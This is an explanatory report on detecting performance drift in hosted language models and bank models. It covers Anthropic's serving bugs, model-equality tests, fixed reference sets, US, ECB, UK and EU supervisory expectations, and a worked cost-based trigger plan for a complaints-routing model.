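| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August, 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
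| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August, 28 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the step that selects the next token | 25 August, 4 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached the same model through Amazon's cloud service were much less affected, and misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too. Two deployers using the same model and prompts could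 therefore have been affected very differently.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and reaches the right answer. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change. Five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic described it to customers in *Model output quality* (2025), published on 9 September.

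A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect with a benchmark, even when it changes the answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 60% when a request is misrouted. If 16% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 270 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 0.8% are misrouted, accuracy falls by 0.24 points, and the test needs almost 100,000 questions.

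Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it now runs continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the faulty token-selection method with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such tests might have caught the compiler bug, though the same prompt could work one time and fail the next.

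### Incidents in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words.

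The last change had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The deletion bug had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, so unit tests can also miss problems. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually rolls out any change that might make answers worse.

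On 27 October 2026, OpenAI began investigating an incident of degraded model performance that affected three parts of its API (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). OpenAI gave no cause in its first notice.

### What a pinned version keeps fixed

Many providers let a deployer pin a version by requesting a dated copy of the model instead of the current one. The GPT-4 study compared two such copies, from March and June. A deployer that had pinned the March copy would have kept using it until the deployer chose to switch or OpenAI withdrew that copy. In 2023, OpenAI kept each copy for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

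Pinning mainly fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet new serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours while its version number stayed the same.

The three changes in spring 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's API. A deployer that called the API directly, with its own system prompt and effort setting, would have avoided them, unlike one that built on Claude Code. Deployers should therefore set and record everything they control, including the prompt, effort level and sampling settings. Effort can also affect a model's stated confidence, as it did for GPT-5.

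### A fixed reference set

To detect changes that pinning doesn't prevent, a deployer can run a fixed set of cases with known answers on a schedule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends standing evaluations because they reveal changes in behaviour before users are affected. Live results can get worse because customers start asking harder questions, but the reference cases stay the same, so any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the model, the software around it or the grader.

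The prime-number study suggests that the set should include cases of both classes, so that the deployer can calculate sensitivity and response bias separately. The set should also include both easy and hard cases, because a model may lose its ability on only one kind. The deployer should store the full answers as well as the marks, to tell a change in formatting from a change in correctness.

The deployer also needs to know how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. Between March and June 2023, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a set of opinion-poll questions changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change. Small test sets give noisy scores. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, its score on 50 tasks run once a day has a standard error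 of almost 6 points. With 300 tasks run five times a day, the standard error is about 1 point.

Comparing answers case by case makes a small test set more informative. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. In a set of 500 questions, that would be 61 changed answers, of which perhaps 41 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the model had not changed, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. A test comparing only the two accuracy figures would give a p-value of 0.07.

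Even a good reference set will miss faults that affect fewer than 1% of requests. To catch these, the deployer can track measures across all live traffic that don't require knowing the correct answer, such as answer length, refusals, unreadable output and characters from the wrong alphabet. A sudden drop in answer length from 821 characters to 4 would be obvious within minutes.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

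A deployer can also test for any change in the text a model produces, without deciding which answers are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several answers to each of a set of prompts from two sources and tests whether the answers from both could come from the same model. The deployer can compare an API's current answers with those from its own copy of the model if the model is open, or with the API's earlier answers if it is closed.

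Their best test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts how often the tokens match. If $m_{PP}$ and $m_{QQ}$ are the average shares of matches within the old answers and within the new ones, and $m_{PQ}$ is the average share between an old answer and a new one, the statistic is

$$m_{PP} + m_{QQ} - 2\,m_{PQ}$$

Suppose two old answers match at 40% of positions on average, two new answers also match at 40%, and an old and a new answer match at 34%. The statistic is then 0.12. If the model hasn't changed, it should be close to 0. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a statistic at least as large as the original.

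In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 produced different text from the weights Meta had released. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt from each source and a 5% significance level, their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered models, including quantized ones, whose weights are stored less precisely to make them cheaper to run.

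*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same kind of test much weaker. For smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20%. When a substitute model wrote 20% of the answers, its power fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate, so it would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault even in the fault's worst hour. The test can also raise an alarm when two reputable providers run the same weights on different software. A deployer comparing an API's current outputs with the API's past outputs may well want to know about a software change, though it could be harmless.

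The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the API, which it ranks among several answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, the ranks are spread evenly, much like the values that PITMonitor checks. Customers of closed models don't have a copy to sample from, so they can't run the test.

As with the population stability index, a positive result on any of these tests doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. A deployer that tests weekly at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. A sensible response to an alarm is to run the reference set and change nothing unless the results show a difference that matters.

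### Classifiers and graders with a fixed cut-off

Many deployers use a hosted model as a classifier, for example to score messages for harmful content and flag those above a cut-off. An update can leave the ranking of messages unchanged but change how many the classifier flags. Suppose a website receives 10,000 messages a month, 500 of them harmful, and flags every message that scores above 0.50. After an update, the odds implied by every score fall by 60%.

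| Old score | New score | Harmful | Harmless | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 300 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 100 | 300 | Yes | No |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 60 | 1,100 | No | No |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 40 | 8,000 | No | No |

AUC is 0.933 both before and after the model changes, but the share of messages flagged falls from 8% to 4%, and the number of harmful messages that get through rises from 100 to 200. Rescoring a stored sample of old messages would show that the model had changed, because the same messages would now get lower scores. Someone watching only the flag rate might conclude instead that users were behaving better. Lowering the cut-off to 0.29 would restore the old decisions exactly.

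The deployer can make this repair only if it has the scores. If the model returns only a label, as in the prime-number test, such as "harmful" or "harmless", the cut-off is inside the model and the deployer can only try to move it by rewording the prompt.

A hosted model that grades another model's answers can also change without notice. Suppose a grader accepted 80% of a customer-service model's answers in spring and accepts 86% in autumn. If the autumn grader accepts 85% of the stored spring answers, the change in the grader accounts for five of the six percentage points. To find out whether the grader has become more accurate or just more lenient, the deployer needs some answers that people have graded, including bad ones, because a more lenient grader would look more accurate on a set of only good answers.

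### Running two versions side by side

When the deployer chooses to switch versions, it can first run both versions on the same live cases while acting only on the old version's output. This shows how many decisions would change and lets the deployer choose a new cut-off before switching.

The deployer can save work by having people check only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, because in the rest both are right or both are wrong. If the versions disagree on 120 of 2,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the new one is right in 75 of these and the old one in 45, the new version is 1.5 percentage points more accurate. This takes 120 checks instead of 2,000. It doesn't show how accurate either version is overall, since both may be wrong where they agree.

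Comparing the old and new versions works less well when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If a lender has to wait a year to learn which loans default and the provider withdraws the old version after a few months, the lender must switch before it knows which version predicts better. It can still store both versions' scores for every loan in the trial and compare their AUC and calibration once the outcomes are known.

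## What bank supervisors ask for since April 2026

Bank supervisors expect banks to monitor both the models they build and the models they buy. In April 2026, US supervisors replaced the fifteen-year-old guidance on this work with a version that excludes generative AI. The November framework that covers generative AI is for bank examiners and sets no requirements for banks.

### The 2011 guidance

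The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly wrote the old guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. It described three parts of validation: evaluating whether the model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness), checking whether the model still works as conditions change (ongoing monitoring), and comparing its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis) (OCC, 2011).

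The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator may have the competence to discover that a scorecard no longer ranks borrowers but lack the influence to get it changed.

SR 11-7 did not set numerical limits for AUC, calibration or anything else. Banks had a common process but chose their own numbers.

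### SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance retains ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and effective challenge.

If outcomes analysis shows material errors, or persistent deviations outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. For a model that deteriorates in use, the agencies also mention overlays, which correct the model's output without changing the model.

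In the year when defaults doubled, the three-band lender could use an overlay to raise its total reserves to cover 300 expected defaults instead of 150. That would be quick, but its probabilities of default (PDs) would still be too low, and so would any interest rates based on them. Recalibration would correct both. In the flat year, only redevelopment might restore the ranking.

The guidance mentions backtesting and outlier analysis but doesn't tell banks to measure ranking and calibration separately, so whether a failure crosses a threshold depends on what the bank chose to measure. The lender would miss the problem in the year its default rate doubled if it had a threshold only for the Gini coefficient, and would miss the problem in the year the rate stayed flat if it had one only for the overall default rate.

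The agencies do not define "persistent" either. Waiting for a second failure reduces false alarms. If years are independent, a sound model would fail a test at the 5% level in two given consecutive years only once in 400 times. But a lender that waits uses the wrong PDs for another year.

How much monitoring a model needs depends on how much the bank relies on it and for what. For a minor model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, if the bank limits the use or monitors the results more closely.

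A bank should monitor a purchased model and compare its predictions with outcomes even if the vendor refuses to reveal its code, data or methods. The bank can still run most of the tests for ranking and calibration, because they need only predictions and outcomes.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore choose how to monitor its models, but may still have to defend the result.

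The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a random forest that predicts default, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision. It also seems to exclude a language model that outputs a PD, even though a PD is a number. The agencies leave the choice of controls for generative and agentic AI to the bank's general risk management.

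### The examiners' framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The name follows a recent executive order. The framework defines super intelligence as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers other models.

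The OCC's framework indicates what an examiner might ask about, but it sets no requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the part on performance monitoring. A bank may fit its metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation to four features of each use:

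- **Potential consequences.** A wrong answer about branch opening hours does less harm than a wrongly declined loan.
- **Autonomy.** If an agent can send payments without approval, nobody may notice an error until the money has gone.
- **Expected variability.** On a daily test of 50 tasks, a model that normally solves 80% would score below 75% by chance on almost one day in five, so an alarm at that level would be useless.
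- **Rate of change.** A yearly review may suit a fixed scorecard but not a hosted model that the provider can replace within months.

Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and the two need different methods. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 50,000 cases, staff who review a random sample of 1,000 cases have only a 2% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 150,000. Average accuracy would barely change even if these errors became ten times as common.

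Morrison Foerster reports that some of the usual principles of model risk management may still be useful for generative AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks if a model gives varying answers to the same question or if a vendor updates the model continuously.

Before deployment and after any material change, the bank may also document when a person should review the system's output or suspend the system. If the bank added a number, this could become a trigger, which is a threshold set in advance along with the action that follows. But a bank that rents a model may not know when a material change has occurred.

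A bank may classify risk by the potential consequences, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

### The ECB's expectations for machine learning

The ECB's guide applies to models that a bank needs permission to use in calculating its capital requirements. The June 2026 edition only removed material on another subject, so the guide's expectations for machine learning date from the July 2025 edition or earlier. Those expectations exclude most traditional scorecards, because the ECB does not count logistic regression as machine learning.

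The ECB wants separate thresholds for backtesting and ranking, so a bank has to monitor both. Under SR 26-2, a US bank could monitor only one. When a breach calls for action, the ECB expects the bank to name a person responsible and set a deadline. The bank must also notify its supervisor of changes to its validation methods, or apply for approval, so it can't replace a test that its model is failing without the supervisor knowing.

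A yearly validation may take up to a year from the date of the data to final approval. The lender has already waited a year to see which borrowers defaulted, so the results may arrive two years after the predictions they test. The ECB expects some checks on complex machine-learning models more often than once a year.

The ECB also expects a bank that uses a self-updating model to justify that choice, monitor the model's performance, and examine how each update affects its outputs and logic. A significant change in the rank order of borrowers counts as a material change, which needs the ECB's permission, so the bank must stop the model from making such a change automatically.

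The bank should also check whether a series of small updates adds up to a material one. Suppose each month's scores correlate at 0.99 with the previous month's, and the monthly changes are independent. After a year, the correlation with the original scores would be about 0.89. Comparing each version only with the one before would miss this, so the bank needs to keep the approved version as a reference.

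The ECB also warns about a calibration error that can exist from a model's first day in use. Banks often use the same borrowers to train a model's ranking and calculate each grade's PD. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in those borrowers, which makes PDs too low for apparently safe customers and too high for apparently risky ones. In an extreme case, a model whose inputs have no relation to default still sorts past borrowers into grades with default rates of 2% and 8%, but new borrowers in both grades would default at about 5%. A bank that first tested calibration a year later could mistake this error for drift.

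The ECB advises banks that use models from outside suppliers to write the criteria that trigger a model change into both their own policy and the supplier's contract. The bank can then make or request the change. This would also be useful for hosted language models, though a bank may have little power to negotiate with a large AI provider.

### The UK's SS1/23

Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. The statement covers all of these banks' models, not only those used for capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, while SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that writes a credit assessment could therefore fall under the UK principles.

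Those principles include performance monitoring and independent validation, but each bank chooses its own thresholds. Banks also have to assess themselves against the principles every year and make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It does not list systems for lending to companies as high-risk. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the system may pose a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

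Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The Act sets no minimum AUC or maximum calibration error, so banks still use their own thresholds. The ECB notes that the Act could also affect models used to calculate capital requirements, because banks are expected to use those models' ratings in their lending decisions.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so deployers should check the amended text for the current date.

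### Should banks set their own thresholds?

| | Covers generative AI? | Who chooses the measures? | Who chooses the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Bank | Bank |
| OCC framework | Yes, mainly | Bank | Bank |
| ECB guide | Only in models that set capital | ECB for its yearly tests, otherwise mostly the bank | Bank |
| SS1/23 | If it meets the definition of a model | Bank | Bank |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk uses | Bank, under financial law | Bank |

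The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the US approach. It argues that SR 11-7 was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. It adds that AI is changing too quickly for a fixed framework.

Flexibility also has a statistical justification. If defaults were independent, the 10% margin that causes a false alarm for the three-band lender in about one year in five would almost never cause one for a lender a hundred times larger.

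A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their use, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its AI, and the bank cannot know which answer will satisfy them. The OCC's November framework partly meets this objection by listing subjects an examiner may raise, but it does not describe a good answer.

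The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had called it guidance. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it concerned whether the agencies had to submit the document to Congress, not whether they could enforce it against banks.

The article's point about agents is stronger. SR 11-7 dealt mainly with individual models, but one agent's output may become another's input. If three agents each make errors in 5% of cases, and the errors are independent, about 14% of cases contain at least one error. Each agent could meet its own threshold while the whole process failed too often. In SR 26-2, supervisors ask banks to consider how models depend on each other, but the guidance excludes agents.

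The lack of common measures seems a bigger problem than the lack of common thresholds. If one bank tolerates a 5% fall in Gini and another tolerates 20%, and both report only that their models are within limits, a supervisor can't tell which model has deteriorated more. If both reported Gini, the calibration intercept and the number of defaults, the supervisor could compare the models whatever the banks' limits were. The ECB's yearly tests of default models already allow this comparison in Europe.

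US supervisors may still propose something similar. In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

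## Which tests and triggers carry over to general-purpose models

Most of the tests that banks and hospitals use need only predicted probabilities and outcomes. A deployer can run them on a language model that does one well-defined job, such as sorting complaints, if the model gives each case a score and someone later decides the right answer. The thresholds carry over less well, because most of them suit a particular sample size and severity of error. Many of the tests can't be used on an assistant that does whatever its users ask, because there is nothing for them to measure.

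### The tests compared

A bank's loan-default model has a yes-or-no outcome, a numeric score and a stable task. It stays frozen until the bank changes it, and its cases are roughly independent outside a recession. Of these assumptions, the one least likely to hold for a hosted language model is that it stays frozen. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model's tools and document retrieval system can drift too.

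The verdicts below are for a hosted model that does a single task and gives each case a score.

| Test or trigger | Detects | Assumes | Does the model meet this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC or Gini against a baseline | Loss of ranking | Yes-or-no outcome, score, stable task | Yes, one task at a time | Usable after a change: new baseline for each version |
| Calibration intercept, slope, ECE | Wrong probabilities | Yes-or-no outcome, score | Yes, once the deployer defines the event | Usable as it stands |
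| Jeffreys test | More events than predicted | Independent cases | Partly, since one fault can affect many cases | Usable after a change: test both directions |
| Basel zones | Too many exceptions | Known exception rate, independent cases | Partly | Usable after a change: recalculate the zones |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Change in the mix of scores or inputs | Fixed bands | Yes | Usable after a change: new cut-offs |
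| Calibration CUSUM | Miscalibration, outcome by outcome | Frozen model, independent cases | Only between version changes | Usable after a change: restart for each version |
| PITMonitor | Change in calibration | Stable conditions before the change | Only between version changes, without seasonal patterns | Usable after a change: restart for each version |
| Slope alarm | Predictions that are too extreme | Frozen model, several events per batch | Only between version changes | Usable after a change: new reference slope for each version |
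| Performance estimated from the model's own probabilities | Lower accuracy or AUC, before outcomes arrive | Calibrated probabilities | Rarely | Unusable on raw confidence |
| Oracle gap | Whether retraining would help | A deployer that can train a fresh model | Usually not | Usable after a change: compare with another model or prompt |
| Profit and loss attribution | Shortcuts in a risk model | An exact second calculation | No | Unusable |
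| Fixed reference set | Change in the model or its software | Answers that stay correct | Yes | Usable as it stands |

### The form of a trigger and its number

The Basel traffic light is designed for 250 days and an expected exception rate of 1%. Its general form, a count with graded zones and a stated false-alarm rate, suits any repeated yes-or-no check, but its boundaries of 5 and 10 exceptions don't carry over to other sample sizes or expected rates. With 400 cases and an expected rate of 10%, a correct model has 40 events on average, and the Basel Committee's method would start the yellow zone at 50 events and the red zone at 64.

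The PSI cut-offs have the same problem. With ten bands and 20,000 cases in each sample, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.10 cut-off. A deployer could instead compare PSI with how much it varied in past months, when the model was working well.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a CUSUM chart to find the point at which a model's answer starts to contain invented facts. In its tests, every detector was set to give a false alarm about once in 100 tokens, and one took an average of 12 tokens to detect a real onset. At that rate, a page of several hundred tokens could contain several false alarms, so a deployer would need a higher threshold and have to accept a longer delay.

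### What 400 labels a month can show

Suppose a company receives 20,000 complaints a month, and a language model estimates the probability that each one needs a specialist. About 10% do. Reviewers label 400 randomly chosen complaints by reading each one and recording whether it needed a specialist.

The standard error of the observed rate is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400}$, or 1.5 percentage points. If the true rate rises to 15% while the average prediction stays at 10%, the gap is more than three standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this gap within a month about 91% of the time.

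AUC is harder to measure. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. For an AUC of $A$, with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases, a common version is

$$SE^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With an AUC of 0.85, 40 specialist cases and 360 others, the standard error is 0.039. If AUC fell to 0.80, a 5% test would notice in only about one month in three. As with the lender's defaulters, the small number of specialist cases is the limit.

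Pooling four months of labels halves the standard error and raises the chance of detecting the fall to about 80%. But if the ranking got worse only two months ago, half of the pooled labels predate the change, so the pooled estimate understates it.

### Which complaints to label

The company can also choose how many of its 400 complaints come from each score band. Suppose the scores are calibrated and fall into three bands, with 12,000 complaints at a probability of 2%, 6,000 at 10% and 2,000 at 58%. AUC is again 0.85. A random sample would contain about 240, 120 and 40 complaints from these bands. The company could instead label 240, 80 and 80, which doubles the number from the high band.

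The company must then weight each label by the number of complaints it represents: 50 in the low band, 75 in the middle band and 25 in the high band. Without the weights, the sample would show a specialist rate of 14.8%, which the company could mistake for the rise to 15% that it wants to detect. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, warns that ignoring uneven sampling can also bias AUC, and studies this kind of weighting as the correction.

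| Labels from low, middle and high bands | Standard error of overall rate | Of rate in high band | Of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 1.5 points | 7.8 points | 0.034 |
| 240, 80, 80 | 1.3 points | 5.5 points | 0.031 |
| 100, 100, 200 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 0.045 |
| 320, 80 and all 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.025 |

(The random sample's AUC has a standard error of 0.034 here because Hanley and McNeil's formula is slightly cautious for these bands.)

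Labelling some extra high-scoring complaints improves all three estimates, but labelling too many makes the AUC estimate much less precise. AUC depends heavily on how many specialist cases have low scores, and 240 labelled complaints from the low band include only about five. One more or one fewer changes the estimated AUC by 0.013. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation of the same problem in medicine, where doctors mostly check the diagnosis of patients with high test results. Corrections for this bias were unreliable when the test had missed few ill patients.

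The last row of the table may require no more reviewing than the others. If the company sends the whole high band to specialists, they can record whether each complaint needed them, and reviewers can use all 400 labels on the other complaints. But the specialists know that the model referred these complaints, so a second reviewer who doesn't know this should check a sample.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bands with extra sampling of cases the model is likely to get wrong. The method estimates error rates, not AUC. On a credit-default dataset, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 710 random ones. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the method did worse than a simpler one without bands.

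Another option is to have a second model label the remaining cases and use the human labels to correct its bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The model's average error crossed the limit at step 280. An alarm that used only human labels went off at about step 530. The combined alarm went off at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest labeller tested. False alarms stayed below the target rate. The gain is modest, partly because the alarm tracks the average error since monitoring began.

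### Thresholds from the cost of errors

Suppose an unnecessary referral wastes $30 of a specialist's time, and a complaint wrongly sent to general staff costs $170 to fix. The company should refer a complaint if its probability $p$ satisfies $170p > 30(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above 15%. It therefore refers only the high band.

Now suppose every complaint's odds of needing a specialist double. The overall rate rises to 15%, and the rate in the middle band rises from 10% to 18%. The 6,000 complaints in that band should go to specialists, but the model still gives them a 10% chance of needing one. The mistake costs about $38,000 a month.

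The company can use this figure to decide how large a gap between the observed rate and the average prediction should lead to an investigation. Suppose that an investigation costs $4,000 and that a shift of this size happens about once in two years. With 240, 80 and 80 labels from the three bands, the expected monthly cost of false alarms and of a first month's delay is:

| Investigate if the gap exceeds | False alarm in a normal month | Chance of missing the shift | Expected cost a month |
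|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 11.9% | 1.0% | $470 |
| 2 points | 5.8% | 2.3% | $260 |
| 2.5 points | 2.4% | 4.6% | $170 |
| 3 points | 0.9% | 8.6% | $170 |
| 4 points | 0.1% | 23% | $370 |

The best threshold is between 2.5 and 3 points. With the same model and labels, it would be just under 2 points if an investigation cost only $400. This dependence on cost is the main reason not to copy another deployer's threshold. Shoeibi and colleagues, for instance, did not base the thresholds in their loan audit on cost.

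The company can also use costs to decide how many labels to buy. If the overall rate stays at 10% but the bands move closer together until AUC has fallen by 0.05, about 138 more specialist cases a month go to general staff and 138 more referrals are unnecessary, which costs about $28,000 a month. Tripling the labels to 1,200 a month would give the company the precision in one month that it now gets in three. At $5 a label, this costs an extra $96,000 over two years. If ranking falls this much once in that time, detecting it two months earlier saves about $55,000. The company should therefore keep pooling three months of labels unless a label costs less than about $2.90.

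### A trigger plan for the complaints model

The company could put these results into a plan with four measures. Anything below amber is green and needs no action.

| Measure | How often | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing decisions that change on 300 stored complaints | Daily | More than in 99% of repeat runs at launch | 9 or more |
| Gap between observed rate and average prediction | Monthly | 2.5 to 4 points, either way | Over 4 points, or amber twice running in the same direction |
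| Fall in AUC since launch, from three months of labels | Quarterly | 0.03 to 0.06 | Over 0.06 |
| Serious cases sent to general staff | As staff report them | | Any |

Each measure needs its own action and somebody who can take it.

- **Stored complaints.** At amber, the engineer on duty repeats the run the same day. At red, the model's owner returns to the previous version or to the old manual rules until the cause is clear.
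- **Calibration gap.** At amber, the owner checks the labels, the mix of complaints and any notices from the vendor within a week. At red, the owner proposes a new intercept and the head of complaints approves it.
- **AUC.** At amber, a validator who doesn't report to the owner looks for types of complaint that the model now ranks badly. At red, the validator can suspend automatic routing while the team tests another prompt or model.
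- **Serious cases.** The head of complaints reviews each one within a day and decides whether complaints of that type should bypass the model.

The validator needs the power to suspend the model. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's November framework describes a human "on the loop" as someone who monitors actively and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Xu also keeps the responses to calibration and ranking problems separate. An alarm about the level of risk leads to recalibration, while an alarm about the slope leads to a review of how scores relate to outcomes. Level alarms may be much more common. On loans from 2016 to 2025, the level alarm was above its threshold in 69 of 116 months for a model that Xu retrained every year, and the main slope alarm never went off.

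With a well-calibrated model, the monthly gap would reach amber by chance about once in 20 months. If the true rate also varies harmlessly by about one point from month to month, this would happen about once in eight months. The company should widen the zones after a year if it sees such variation. A fall of 0.05 in AUC would trigger at least an amber in about 85% of quarters, and false ambers would occur in about 5% of quarters. These rates assume the AUC at launch is known exactly. If the company estimated it from only 1,200 labels, false ambers would occur in about 12% of quarters on average, so extra labels at launch are worth buying.

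### When the vendor changes the model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a new version from a vendor should be validated afresh, not treated as a routine software update. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. The complaints company can do most of this validation quickly by running the new version on the 1,200 complaints it labelled in the past three months.

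Both versions then score the same complaints, so much of the chance error cancels out. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.011, compared with 0.025 for two separate samples of complaints, so a fall of 0.03 would be clear. The company needs only the old version's stored scores, so the comparison is possible even after the vendor has withdrawn that version.

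The company should next fit a new intercept, check the slope, and count how many complaints would cross the 15% cut-off. If the new version passes, the quarterly AUC and any CUSUM chart start again from its results. Pooling labels from before and after the switch would produce an AUC that does not describe either version.

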